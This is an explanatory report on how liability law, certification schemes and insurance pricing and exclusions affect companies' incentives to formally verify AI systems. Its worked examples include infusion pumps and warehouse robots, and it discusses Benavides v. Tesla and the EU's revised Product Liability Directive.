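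Most neural-network verifiers do not yet output checkable proofs, so a customer has to either trust the tool and whoever ran it or repeat the whole computation. Checking a proof or repeating the computation requires the network itself, which many developers keep secret. A customer who cannot get the network must rely on an assessor, so the assessor's incentives matter as much as they did in Gujarat.

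Even with a perfect checker, someone has to choose the specification. A seller who can't buy a false proof can still pay for a true proof of something easy, and an assessor who wants repeat business has a reason to suggest one. The specification can be a sensible one that covers only part of the system. Nethermind cites Balancer, a blockchain trading system that lost about $128 million to an attacker in November 2025 although parts of it had been formally verified. Nethermind also cites Cryspen, which maintains verified cryptographic libraries. The bugs found over years of use were in the specifications or in the unverified code around the libraries.

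The seller can also choose which results to publish. Suppose the drone maker tries to prove ten properties of its detector, succeeds with seven, and finds counterexamples to the other three. It can advertise only the seven. This is less misleading than publishing only the tests it passed, because a seller who repeats a noisy test often enough will eventually pass by luck, whereas failed attempts don't make a valid proof any less valid. But the customer still doesn't hear about the three counterexamples, which may be what she most needed to know.

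Unravelling could solve this if customers knew which properties a seller should report on. A customer who sees seven proofs can't tell that three are missing unless every maker of obstacle detectors reports on the same standard list of ten properties. The list would have to come from someone other than the seller, such as a regulator or a group of large customers. The Gujarat remedy could apply to the people who write the list. A third party would choose them and pay them a flat fee that did not depend on how many products passed.

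Someone also has to measure in the field how often the drones meet conditions that the proof does not cover, such as thick fog. That person can skew the readings as easily as a boiler-stack measurement.

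## How liability law rewards assurance, or fails to

When a product injures someone, a court may judge its maker under negligence or strict liability. Under negligence, the maker pays only if it took less care than the law required. Under strict liability, it pays for the harm its product caused even if it was careful. A strictly liable company therefore gains from any formal proof that saves it more in damages than the proof costs, while a company judged under negligence gains only if courts expect a careful maker to have one.

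### What each standard does to the demand for proof

American courts often describe the required care with a formula from *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour. Judge Learned Hand reasoned that a defendant is negligent if it omitted a precaution for which

B < P × L

B is the cost of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the resulting loss. Most precautions reduce a risk without removing it, so economists compare B with how much the precaution lowers P × L.

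Suppose a company makes infusion pumps in which a neural network sets the flow rate of a drug, and a serious failure would cause $30 million of harm. The company can run ordinary tests, add a monitor that stops the pump at a dangerous flow rate, or add the monitor and prove that it works for every reading.

| Care taken | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of accident | Expected harm | Cost plus harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
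| Tests | $0.1m | 1 in 30 | $1.0m | $1.1m |
| Tests and monitor | $0.3m | 1 in 50 | $0.6m | $0.9m |
| Tests, monitor and proof | $0.5m | 1 in 100 | $0.3m | $0.8m |

The proof costs $200,000 and prevents $300,000 of expected harm, so Hand's formula requires it. Under strict liability, the company pays for all the harm its system causes, so it buys the proof whatever courts think of formal verification. Under negligence, it pays for harm only if it falls short of the standard of care. If courts accept tests alone as meeting that standard, the company spends $100,000 on tests and doesn't buy the proof.

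If courts do expect a proof, negligence gives the company a stronger incentive to get one than strict liability does. Moving from the monitor to the proof then saves the company $400,000 a year under negligence, compared with $100,000 under strict liability, because a company that meets the negligence standard no longer pays for the accidents that still happen.

Courts usually start from industry custom, but it doesn't bind them. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's cases, tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners had installed receivers, but Hand held the tugs' owners responsible anyway, because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a useful device. By the same reasoning, a court could fault a company for omitting a proof that none of its competitors bought.

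A negligence claim based on a failure to use formal verification would be hard to win. The injured person has to name the missing precaution and show that it would probably have prevented the accident. For a neural network, an expert would have to testify that a verifier available at the time could handle the network and that the property it proved would have covered what went wrong. The defendant could reply that the best tool in the 2026 verification competition failed to settle more than a third of the queries about small vision transformers. Proofs about monitors and other ordinary code are easier to present as reasonable care, because the tools are older and more reliable.

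Neither standard has much effect on a judgment-proof company. A pump maker with only $6 million to lose would save $80,000 a year in expected payments by adding the monitor, which costs $200,000. Under strict liability, the company buys the proof only if it has at least $20 million to lose. Under a negligence standard that requires the proof, $12 million is enough, because buying the proof removes all its liability. One remedy is to require such companies to buy insurance, though Faure and Li (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and (Compulsory) Insurance*, would require it only where an activity may cause serious damage and lead to insolvency.

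American product liability is strict in name, but for design defects it often works like negligence. Under one of the two tests Florida courts use, the plaintiff must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced a foreseeable risk. Liability is much closer to strict for manufacturing defects, where a unit departs from its intended design. Learned components rarely have such defects, because every copy contains the same network. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, the plaintiffs suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as manufacturing defects, but the judge rejected the claim because there was no evidence that the car differed from Tesla's intended design.

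### What the plaintiffs faulted in Benavides v. Tesla

*Benavides* is the most important American verdict so far on a product with a learned component. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at 62 miles an hour and hit a parked SUV, which struck two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon died and Dillon Angulo was seriously injured.

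The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the undisputed facts. The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the SUV, but it gave no warning of them and never used its emergency brakes. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the 45-mile-an-hour limit on the cruise control. He conceded that he could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away if he had been looking.

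On this evidence, the car's perception worked, so a proof about the neural network would have been beside the point. The plaintiffs faulted what Tesla had built around it, and each of their complaints corresponds to a specification that engineers could have written down:

| What the plaintiffs faulted | A specification that would address it | What the proof would rest on |
|---|---|---|
| Autopilot worked on a county road, although the manual limited its steering function to highways and limited-access roads | Autopilot engages only on approved types of road | Ordinary code and an accurate map |
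| Driver monitoring was weak: McGee had 23 lockouts for inattention in three months, and often cleared them by shifting into Park and back | After a lockout, Autopilot stays off for the rest of the journey | Ordinary code |
| The car did not warn or brake for hazards outside its lane | If the car's path leads to a detected obstacle, it warns and then brakes | Ordinary code, a model of the car's motion and a reliable detector |

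The first two specifications would have been fairly easy to verify, but Tesla had not adopted them. Proving that the software did what Tesla intended would not have helped Tesla, since the plaintiffs' complaint was about the behavior Tesla intended.

In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal Autopilot crash. CBT News' *Judge rejects Tesla's Autopilot fatality case* puts the compensatory damages at $19.5 million for Benavides's estate and $23.1 million for Angulo, and the jurors added $200 million in punitive damages. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) reported that in February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, holding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it. Tesla has appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida.

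The appeal will test how far industry custom protects a company. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed with three other business groups, argues that none of the missing features was customary in 2019 and that ordinary buyers would not have expected them. It adds that a car that brakes for hazards outside its lane will sometimes brake when there is no hazard, and a following car may hit it. This argument fits Hand's formula, in which B should include any new danger a precaution creates. It is much weaker against keeping Autopilot off unsuitable roads, because drivers would mainly lose some convenience.

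Custom matters even more for the punitive damages, which make up over four-fifths of the award. In *Tesla v. Banner* (2025), a Florida appeals court barred punitive damages over Autopilot because the system was state-of-the-art and complied with industry and regulatory standards. Bloom declined to follow that decision. She had evidence that Tesla knew of the danger and could have cured it, and that other manufacturers had avoided it. If the Eleventh Circuit prefers the reasoning in *Banner*, a company that keeps up with its competitors will face little risk of punitive damages and have less reason to buy assurance that its competitors don't buy.

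The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit punitive damages to three times compensatory damages, a cap of about $128 million. 快科技's *Model S自动驾驶致路人死亡 特斯拉被判赔2.4亿美元！三州总检察长要求撤销判决* (2026), a Chinese report on their brief, also describes SB 1616, a Florida bill to limit the liability of makers of driver-assistance systems. The bill died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can reintroduce it.

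In a California case, a jury might have had to consider the learned component itself. In February 2023, a Model S on Autopilot hit a fire engine parked across a motorway at about 70 miles an hour, killing Genesis Mendoza and seriously injuring his brother. According to IT之家's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026), Tesla settled on confidential terms shortly before trial, as it has in several similar cases. Such settlements compensate victims and cost Tesla money, but other companies can't learn from them what care a court would have required.

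Courts are also starting to apply product law to chatbots. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a case about a teenager's suicide, another federal judge in Florida allowed product liability claims against the maker of a chatbot app to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas it expressed. California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, prevents a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from escaping liability by arguing that the system acted autonomously.

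### Evidence that can be used against its owner

Punitive damages depend largely on what a company knew. After a fatal Tesla crash in 2016, the National Transportation Safety Board recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers restrict driver-assistance systems to the conditions they were designed for. Tesla did not respond. The plaintiffs in *Benavides* used that recommendation, along with evidence Tesla collected itself. Its cars had logged McGee's lockouts, and 47 of 675 drivers in a survey it commissioned in Germany thought the car could drive itself.

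Whenever a formal verifier fails to prove a property because the property is false, it produces evidence of a fault. This evidence is a counterexample, a specific input on which the product breaks its specification, and the company's files show when the company learned of it. Suppose that a fault has a 1% chance each year of causing $120 million of harm, that the company would have to pay a third of this, and that repairing the fault costs $1 million a year.

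- If the company never looks for the fault, it expects to pay $400,000 a year.
- If it finds the fault and leaves it, and a jury would add $200 million for that, it expects to pay $2.4 million a year.
- If it finds the fault and repairs it, it pays $1 million.

The repair is worthwhile for society, since it prevents $1.2 million of expected harm. Once the company knows about the fault, the threat of punitive damages leads it to make the repair. But it would have been $600,000 a year better off if it had never run the verifier.

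This incentive to stay ignorant is weaker because a court may treat deliberate ignorance as recklessness, and hiding evidence carries its own penalties. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) notes suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data from the crash, and Electrek, a news site about electric vehicles, reports that the judge later sanctioned the company for "willful" conduct. US federal courts generally exclude evidence of repairs made after an accident when a plaintiff offers it to prove fault, so that companies aren't afraid to make them, but no similar rule protects the results of tests run before an accident.

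A company can have its lawyers commission the verification and claim that the report is confidential legal advice. That may keep the report out of court, though not the underlying facts. But showing the report to customers would risk that protection, so the company gives up the extra sales that might have paid for the work.

Liability law rewards verification during development much more clearly than verification of products already on the market. If engineers find a counterexample and fix it before the product goes on sale, that is evidence of care. If they find it when 100,000 units are already in use, the company may have to choose between an expensive recall and a damaging record that it knew of the fault and did not act.

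### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

European law is moving closer to strict liability for software. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, whether it comes on a device or through the cloud, and the developer of an AI system as a manufacturer. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless.

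The Directive covers only death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property not used exclusively for work, and the destruction of personal data files. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a company selling an AI agent under its own brand is therefore liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money the agent loses. The Directive thus gives the pump maker a reason to buy a proof, but gives none to a company whose agent makes payments.

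A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. If a patient claims that the pump's monitor ignored a dangerous flow rate, a valid proof that the code running in the pump at the time never does so is about as good an answer as a court could get. The proof doesn't help if the patient replies that the company set the limit too high or that the sensor failed.

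Statistics can also establish a defect. Mondaq's *Defective by design* describes a 2015 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice on pacemakers and implanted defibrillators. The court held that a device could count as defective if it belonged to a group with an unusually high failure rate, even if nobody had shown that particular device to be faulty. A proof that the pump's software meets its specification would not defeat such a claim if patients were being injured unusually often.

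The Directive's disclosure rules apply whether or not a company verifies its products. Once a claimant has made a plausible case, the court can order the maker to hand over relevant evidence, subject to limits that protect trade secrets. For a verified product, this could include the specification, its assumptions and any failed attempts at proof. A seller that advertises seven proofs but omits three counterexamples may have to disclose all ten results in court. If it refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective.

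The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the damage. When technical complexity makes a case excessively difficult to prove, the claimant only has to show that a defect, or its role in the damage, is likely. Neural networks are obvious candidates for this rule, because even their developers often can't explain a particular output.

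The maker can rebut all these presumptions, and a proof is better for this than a test report because it rules out the alleged fault for every input in its range. The dispute is then about whether the inputs during the accident were within that range, so a company that wants to rely on its proof needs to record its product's inputs. If the pump kept no log of its sensor readings, even a valid proof might not settle the matter.

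The Directive's state-of-the-art defence becomes harder for companies to use as verifiers improve. A maker escapes liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), a case on the earlier directive, the Court of Justice judged this by the most advanced knowledge accessible, not by industry practice. If a publicly available verifier can find a dangerous input in ten minutes, a company will struggle to argue that the fault was undiscoverable, even if none of its competitors used the tool. The defence is more plausible for large language models, which no current verifier can handle as a whole, but the defect may still have been discoverable through ordinary testing.

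If the maker keeps control of a product after the sale, for example by sending updates, the relevant knowledge also includes what people could have discovered during that period. This gives the maker a reason to run new verifiers on products it has already sold. A Florida court, by contrast, judges a 2019 car by the knowledge available in 2019. Member states may also withdraw the defence for particular types of product.

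EU governments have until 9 December 2026 to write the Directive into national law, and some will miss the deadline. Januschewsky (2026), in *Neue Produkthaftung*, reported on 4 December that Austria's government had not yet sent a bill to parliament, although consultation on the draft had ended on 12 November. An EU directive does not by itself create obligations between private parties, so until Austria passes its law, someone injured there will generally have to sue a company under the old statute. Even in countries that meet the deadline, the old rules still apply to products already on the market, so it may take years for courts to show how they treat a proof.

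The AI Liability Directive, a companion to the product rules that the European Commission proposed in 2022 and withdrew in 2025, would have helped people who sued over careless use of AI, including for kinds of loss the product rules leave out. It would have let courts order disclosure and, in some cases, presume that the defendant's fault led to the AI system's harmful output. Brando Benifei, a member of the European Parliament, discussed the resulting gaps in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir 2026). The Parliament's centrist parties disagree about whether to bring such rules back, according to *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc 2026). For now, claims that a deployer used an AI system carelessly depend mostly on each country's law.

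### How contracts move the loss

A contract cannot take away an injured person's rights under the Directive, but it can determine which company bears the cost. AI developers' standard terms for business customers commonly cap the developer's liability at the fees the customer paid over the previous twelve months. Developers often also promise to cover lawsuits against their customers, but usually only those alleging infringement of copyright or other intellectual property.

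Suppose the pump maker builds its product on another company's model, which costs it $60,000 a year. If a fault in the model leads to a $30 million accident, the pump maker can recover at most $60,000, or 0.2% of the loss. The patient may be able to sue the developer directly if the model itself was a defective component. If the loss is purely financial, the customer usually can't do so. ActuIA gives the example of JPMorgan, which makes the customer bear losses caused by an AI agent.

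These terms put the loss on the pump maker, which can't verify the network because it doesn't have it. It can verify its own monitor and check individual outputs, and its contract gives it a good reason to do both. The developer has the network but has little to lose under the contract if the network fails. Such caps therefore shift demand from proofs about the model to proofs about the code around it. A large customer may negotiate a higher cap, but a small one usually has to accept the standard terms.

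*Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2026) analyses whether this division is sensible. In its model, an expert such as a doctor chooses between a safe action and a risky one, which causes harm H to someone else with probability q. An AI system of reliability ρ gives her advice that is right with probability (1 + ρ)/2. She can pay to check the advice, which exposes a hallucination (a confident but baseless answer) with probability m. The developer can pay to raise ρ, but the expert cannot observe whether it has.

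If the expert is liable, she checks the advice exactly when checking is worthwhile for society. But the developer invests nothing in reliability, because it doesn't pay for any harm and can't charge more for improvements that customers can't see.

If the developer is liable instead, it does invest. When the expert takes the risky action on the AI system's advice without checking, the expected harm is

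q × H × (1 − ρ)/2

so each extra unit of reliability saves the developer qH/2. If she checks, some hallucinations never cause harm, and the saving falls to (1 − m)qH/2. With q at 0.3, H at $1 million and m at 0.6, raising reliability by one percentage point is worth $1,500 per decision to the developer if the expert doesn't check, but only $600 if she does.

Making the developer liable also distorts the expert's behaviour. She may stop checking, because someone else will pay for her mistakes. But if she cares enough about her reputation, she may check too much, or avoid a risky action that would have been worthwhile. De Chiara and colleagues conclude that the expert should be liable only when checking is critical and she would not do it otherwise. Once the technology is reliable enough without checking, making the developer liable is better, so the best rule may change as AI improves.

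The finding that developers invest nothing when users are liable assumes that users can't see how reliable a system is. De Chiara and colleagues contrast their work with an earlier model by Hay and Spier (2005), in which buyers can see how much a manufacturer has invested in safety. In that model, making users alone liable gives everyone the right incentives, provided users can pay. A checkable proof brings the market closer to Hay and Spier's model. A liable pump maker would pay more for a component with a proved bound on its output, so the developer would have a reason to supply one even if it were never liable. No specification defines a correct answer for a chatbot's medical advice, so there is nothing to prove and the original finding still applies.

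### Protection in exchange for a certificate

Some lawmakers have offered companies less liability in return for assurance. The US SAFETY Act of 2002, for example, does this for anti-terrorism products such as scanners and security services. A company can apply to the Department of Homeland Security for either of two levels of protection. "Designation" caps its liability for an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry, and rules out punitive damages. "Certification" gives it a defence that a claimant can defeat only by showing fraud or wilful misconduct in the application. Before certifying a product, the department reviews whether it will perform as intended, conforms to the seller's specifications and is safe for its intended use.

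Courts have had little chance to test these protections. After a gunman killed 60 people at a Las Vegas concert in 2017, the hotel company MGM argued that its security contractor's certification barred the victims' claims, but it settled before any court decided the point.

In its original form, California's SB 813, introduced in 2025, would have let private bodies approved by the state's attorney general certify AI models, and given developers of certified models legal protection against claims for personal injury and property damage. Two bills were introduced in Congress the same year. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue their developers under federal law, while the RISE Act would protect developers from some lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their systems, provided that the developers publish certain documentation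 about the model. That condition rewards disclosure, but a developer could meet it without proving anything about the model.

In the infusion pump example, if a certificate removes all liability and requires a proof, the maker spends $500,000 and buys the proof, which is the best choice for society. If the certificate requires only tests, the maker spends $100,000 on them, even though strict liability would have led it to buy the proof. Removing liability then costs society $300,000 a year. In both cases, patients bear any remaining harm.

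Whether protection rewards box-ticking therefore depends mainly on who sets the pass mark. Certifiers that compete for developers' fees have a reason to set it low, and TRUSTe's lenient privacy seal outlasted its stricter rival. A government department has less reason to please applicants, but its standards may fall behind the technology. An outdated certificate is worse than an outdated custom, because a court can reject a custom, as Hand did in the tug owners' case.

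Supporters of a shield can point out that no pump maker knows whether a jury would give it any credit for a proof. A clear promise of protection could persuade companies to buy proofs before courts expect them. Under a mild version of the shield, a certificate would create a presumption of reasonable care that an injured person could rebut.

Lawmakers could also limit the protection to the failures that the proof rules out. That would prevent a narrow proof from excusing other failures, but it would remove most of the reward. A company with a correct proof already has a strong defence against claims that its product failed in a way the proof rules out, so the protection would mainly save it legal fees. Companies would pay most for protection against failures that nobody had examined.

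## How insurers price, exclude and set conditions on AI risk

Most companies that might face a large damages claim insure against it, so how liability affects their behaviour depends partly on the insurer. Once the drone maker is insured, for example, verification lowers its accident costs only if the insurer charges less for a verified product.

### What makes up a premium

A premium has to cover the claims the insurer expects to pay, plus a loading for its running costs, the capital it holds against a bad year, and the uncertainty in its estimate of those claims. Suppose a company makes warehouse robots that steer with a neural network, and its insurer estimates a 4% chance each year of a serious accident, at a cost of $6 million.

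| Part of the premium | How the insurer arrives at it | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | 4% of $6 million | $240,000 |
| Running costs | Commission, underwriting and claims handling | $80,000 |
| Capital | A 10% return on $500,000 of capital | $50,000 |
| Uncertainty | Half a percentage point added to the chance of an accident | $30,000 |
| Total | | $400,000 |

Evidence about the robot can lower every part of the premium. If the underwriter concludes from tests that the chance of an accident is 3% rather than 4%, expected claims fall by $60,000. More tests might leave the estimate at 4% but make the underwriter more certain of it, which could lower the premium by up to $30,000. A clear report from a trusted assessor also saves the underwriter some time. An underwriter who knows little about a robot will charge roughly the average for all robot makers, so makers of safe robots have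 a reason to show their evidence.

For AI, the cost of capital may matter most in setting the premium. If 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million, and their losses are independent, the insurer expects ten losses a year and will very rarely see more than 20. It can manage with $10 million of capital on top of the $10 million it collects for expected claims, and a 10% return on that capital adds $1,000 to each premium. If all 1,000 companies instead rely on one AI model and fail together or not at all, expected claims are still $10 million a year, but the insurer needs $1 billion for the year when the model fails, $990 million of it from capital. At the same 10% return, that capital adds $99,000 to each premium, though expected claims are only $10,000 per company. Few customers would pay that, so an insurer that fears correlated losses will usually exclude them or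 keep its limits low.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, propose a formula for AI agents, systems that plan and act with little supervision:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

Severity is the cost of an incident, probability is the chance of an incident per unit of use, and exposure is the amount of use. The next three terms adjust the price for the system's design and safeguards, for the industry in which it is used, and for correlated losses. Trout, the lead author, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up that certifies AI agents and arranges insurance for them.

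Because claims data on agents are scarce, Trout and colleagues propose that underwriters estimate these quantities from tests. Performance evaluations run the system on realistic tasks to measure how often it fails, and in red teaming, testers attack it to find out how badly it can fail. Trout and colleagues expect such tests to remain useful even when more claims data exist, because past claims involve older systems and, they say, the length of task an agent can complete doubles roughly every four months.

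A formal proof is harder to enter into the formula because it gives no failure rate. The underwriter has to estimate what share of losses comes from the kind of failure the proof rules out.

### Nine tests of insurability

Insurers often judge a new risk by nine criteria that Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re, published in 1982. The Geneva Association (2025), the insurance industry's international think tank, applied them to generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content). Jia, Eling and Wang (2025), in *Gen AI Risks for Businesses*, a summary of the same work, single out three criteria that it fails. A dash in the table marks a criterion that generative AI doesn't fail outright, though most of these still cause insurers some difficulty.

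| Criterion | A risk is insurable if… | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Randomness | losses happen by chance | – |
| Maximum possible loss | the insurer could survive the worst case | Fails |
| Average loss | a typical claim is moderate | Fails |
| Frequency | losses are common enough to estimate | – |
| Information | the insurer knows nearly as much as the customer | Fails |
| Premium | the price covers the insurer's costs and customers can afford it | – |
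| Limits | the insurer will offer about as much cover as customers need | – |
| Public policy | society accepts the cover | – |
| Law | the law permits the cover and is clear enough to work with | – |

The Geneva Association calls the exercise inherently subjective, and a different panel might have judged one or two criteria differently. But the average loss is clearly a problem, because the amounts at stake vary so widely. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives examples of what can follow when a system confidently states something false, including a loss of 812 Canadian dollars over a mistake by Air Canada's chatbot and a $110 million defamation claim against Google.

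A proof would help an underwriter most by giving her information she can check without trusting the customer. She still wouldn't know how the customer uses the system, because the proof doesn't describe that.

A proof can also reduce the maximum possible loss. Suppose an AI agent makes payments, and ordinary code around it blocks any payment that would take the day's total above $50,000. A proof that this code works correctly guarantees that the agent can't pay out more than that in a day, whatever the model does. But the insurer can cap its own loss without a proof by writing a limit into the policy. The customer or the victims then bear any loss above the limit, so the proof is worth more to them than to the insurer.

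The Geneva Association finds that older kinds of AI, which predict or classify within a narrow task, are much easier to insure than generative AI. Formal verifiers also work best on these older systems. Insurers therefore most need better evidence about large language models, for which formal proof is least useful.

Demand for cover appears strong. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, over 90% saw value in cover for generative AI, and more than two-thirds would pay at least 10% extra for it. The association warns that this stated willingness to pay is surprisingly high. Interest was greatest among heavy users and companies that had already had severe failures, the pattern adverse selection would produce.

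### What the new exclusions remove

Until recently, most business policies didn't mention AI, so they covered many of the losses it caused without charging for them. Insurers call this silent cover. Verisk, whose Insurance Services Office writes standard wording for American insurers, has offered them three optional exclusions since January 2026. Jergler (2026), in *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*, gives Verisk's description of each:

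- CG 40 47 applies to commercial general liability policies, the standard cover against claims by outsiders. It excludes bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) if they arise out of generative AI.
- CG 40 48 applies to the same policies but excludes only personal and advertising injury.
- CG 35 08 applies to separate cover for products a company has sold and work it has finished. It excludes bodily injury and property damage.

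Some insurers have written broader exclusions of their own. One by W.R. Berkley bars claims over "any actual or alleged use, deployment, or development of Artificial Intelligence" by anyone, according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* from Big I, a trade association of insurance agents. CSIS points out that the insurer can invoke this exclusion even if a plaintiff only alleges that AI was involved. The law firm Fenwick's *The End of ‘Silent AI’?* reports such "absolute" exclusions in policies that cover company directors and in those that cover claims by employees.

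It is unclear how many policies now contain an AI exclusion. Rosanes, in *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy*, reports that Trades Coverage, an insurance marketplace, counted 4,078 state-level filing records up to 31 July 2026, of which 2,369 were in force. This count does not measure policies, because an insurer that files one form in 40 states can generate 40 records, and a filing only lets the insurer attach the form to policies. The headline of a later article, Rosanes (2026), *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies*, conflates these records with policies.

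More than 60 insurers filed for AI exclusions in 2026, according to CSIS, and an April news report it cites said state regulators had approved over 80% of the requests. AIG obtained the option to exclude AI but had no plans to use it. Joe Lam, who helped write Verisk's forms, told Jergler in July that he didn't know how many insurers were adopting them. Competition may discourage some insurers from excluding AI, since such a policy is less attractive to a business that uses AI everywhere. *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says* (Saini, 2026) reports that the head of Marsh, a large insurance broker, called for a more nuanced approach. Some insurers in Britain are instead changing their policies to cover AI explicitly, according to Law360's *UK Carriers Tackle 'Silent AI' In Policy Updates*.

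### Whether a network in a machine counts as generative AI

Verisk's definition of generative AI covers any machine-learning system that learned from data and has "the ability to create content or responses". Its examples are text, images, audio, video and code, but the list is open-ended. A chatbot clearly fits the definition, but a network that steers a warehouse robot or sets the flow rate in an infusion pump is harder to classify.

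The maker has a good argument that it is still covered. A detector that marks a pedestrian in a camera image isn't creating content in the ordinary sense, and the word "generative" would be pointless if the definition included every neural network. Big I makes the same distinction between AI that processes data and makes decisions and AI that creates something new. American courts also tend to interpret an ambiguous exclusion against the insurer that wrote it.

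The insurer would rely on the word "responses". A flow rate is a response to a sensor reading, and the definition doesn't require a response to be in words. The insurer's case is stronger if the machine contains a language model, as some newer robots do. Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions include. To show why insurers worry, Lyons describes how a badly calibrated vision system on a production line could pass thousands of defective units before anyone noticed. A court may have to settle whether Verisk's wording would exclude the resulting claims. Berkley's wording leaves much less room for argument, because it isn't limited to generative AI.

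The exclusions could also apply to products that contain no neural network. If a company used a language model to write the pump's monitor, and a fault in the monitor injured a patient, an insurer could argue that the injury arose out of generative AI, since code is one of Verisk's examples. The monitor might have such a fault even if the company had a machine-checked proof about the code, because the specification could have been wrong. Verisk's descriptions of its forms mention no exception for verified or certified systems.

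An exclusion can still increase the demand for proof. If the drone maker's insurer has been charging a flat rate and now excludes the detector, the maker bears that risk again and regains its $200,000 incentive to verify the detector. The incentive is weaker for a maker with only $10 million to lose, and without insurance its victims may go unpaid.

A company has to know about an exclusion before it can respond. More than 60% of the medium-sized and large companies in the Geneva Association's survey believed they already had cover for generative AI. Hinton (2026) interviewed Erin Kenneally for *AI Exclusions Are Spreading. Most Companies Don't Know They've Lost Cover*. Kenneally, whose company sells risk evidence to underwriters, thinks many businesses have lost cover without realising it.

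### Insurance written for AI

Affirmative cover, which explicitly includes AI losses, comes mostly from specialist insurers, who differ widely in the evidence they ask for.

| Insurer or agency | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re (aiSure) | Poor performance by an AI system, for its developer or its users | Examination by experts; the measured error rate helps set the price |
| Armilla | Legal costs and damages when a model performs badly, including hallucinations | Assessment of the model's performance |
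| Testudo | Claims against companies that use another company's generative AI | An external review, without a lengthy audit |
| CFC | AI losses, within seven of its existing product lines | Probably the usual questions for each line |
| AIUC | Harm caused by AI agents | Certification to AIUC-1, its own standard |

Munich Re's aiSure is the closest to a product guarantee. One version, described by the Geneva Association, pays when the AI system fails to perform, even if no one brings a legal claim. Payouts therefore depend directly on the system's error rate, which testing can measure. In an example from CSIS, Munich Re did its own evaluation of a mortgage-screening tool before insuring the tool's performance.

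Armilla sells policies, backed by syndicates in the Lloyd's of London market, that cover regulatory violations as well as a model's errors. Testudo, also connected to Lloyd's, designed its cover to fill the gap that Verisk's exclusions leave, including bodily injury and property damage. Its customers are companies that use chatbots and similar tools from outside suppliers. When it launched, it would not insure the companies best placed to verify anything about a model, which are developers and those that customise a foundation model (a large general-purpose model on which others build).

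Big I says Testudo's policy involves no "invasive, time-consuming audits". National Mortgage News' *Insurers likely to exclude gen AI, startups wait in wings* reports that Testudo can price a company's risk from an external review. This makes the insurance easier to sell, but an underwriter who relies on an external review can't see much of the company's engineering, so a careful customer may find it hard to earn a lower price. CFC added AI cover to its existing lines in June 2026. That is convenient for buyers but gives them little reason to commission new evidence unless CFC asks for it.

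The buyer normally pays for the evidence. When the insurer examines the system, it recovers the cost through a fee or the premium, so Testudo's light review costs its customers little. AIUC's approach puts the burden of an audit on the applicant, which may also have to fix its system to pass.

CSIS puts the highest limits for specialist cover at $25–50 million per customer, and Trout and colleagues also give a current maximum of $50 million. A $50 million policy could have covered the roughly $43 million in compensatory damages against Tesla in *Benavides*, but not the much larger punitive damages, which Florida law generally doesn't let a company insure for its own fault.

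Affirmative cover may exclude losses caused by defects in the underlying model. Trout and colleagues recommend that insurers exclude losses from foundation-model failures for now, because three suppliers account for over 80% of the business market and one fault could produce claims from thousands of customers. They concede that this exclusion is hard to apply. If a chatbot invents a refund policy, it may be impossible to tell without detailed logs whether the fault lay in the model or in the instructions and documents the business using it had supplied.

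### AIUC-1 and the ElevenLabs policy

AIUC combines a standard, AIUC-1, with an audit and insurance. Trout and colleagues compare AIUC-1 with three other frameworks: ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI; the AI Risk Management Framework of NIST, the US standards institute; and STAR for AI, from the Cloud Security Alliance. All four require or recommend testing, but only AIUC-1 sets results that a system has to achieve. AIUC revises AIUC-1 every quarter. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC and disclose this conflict of interest.

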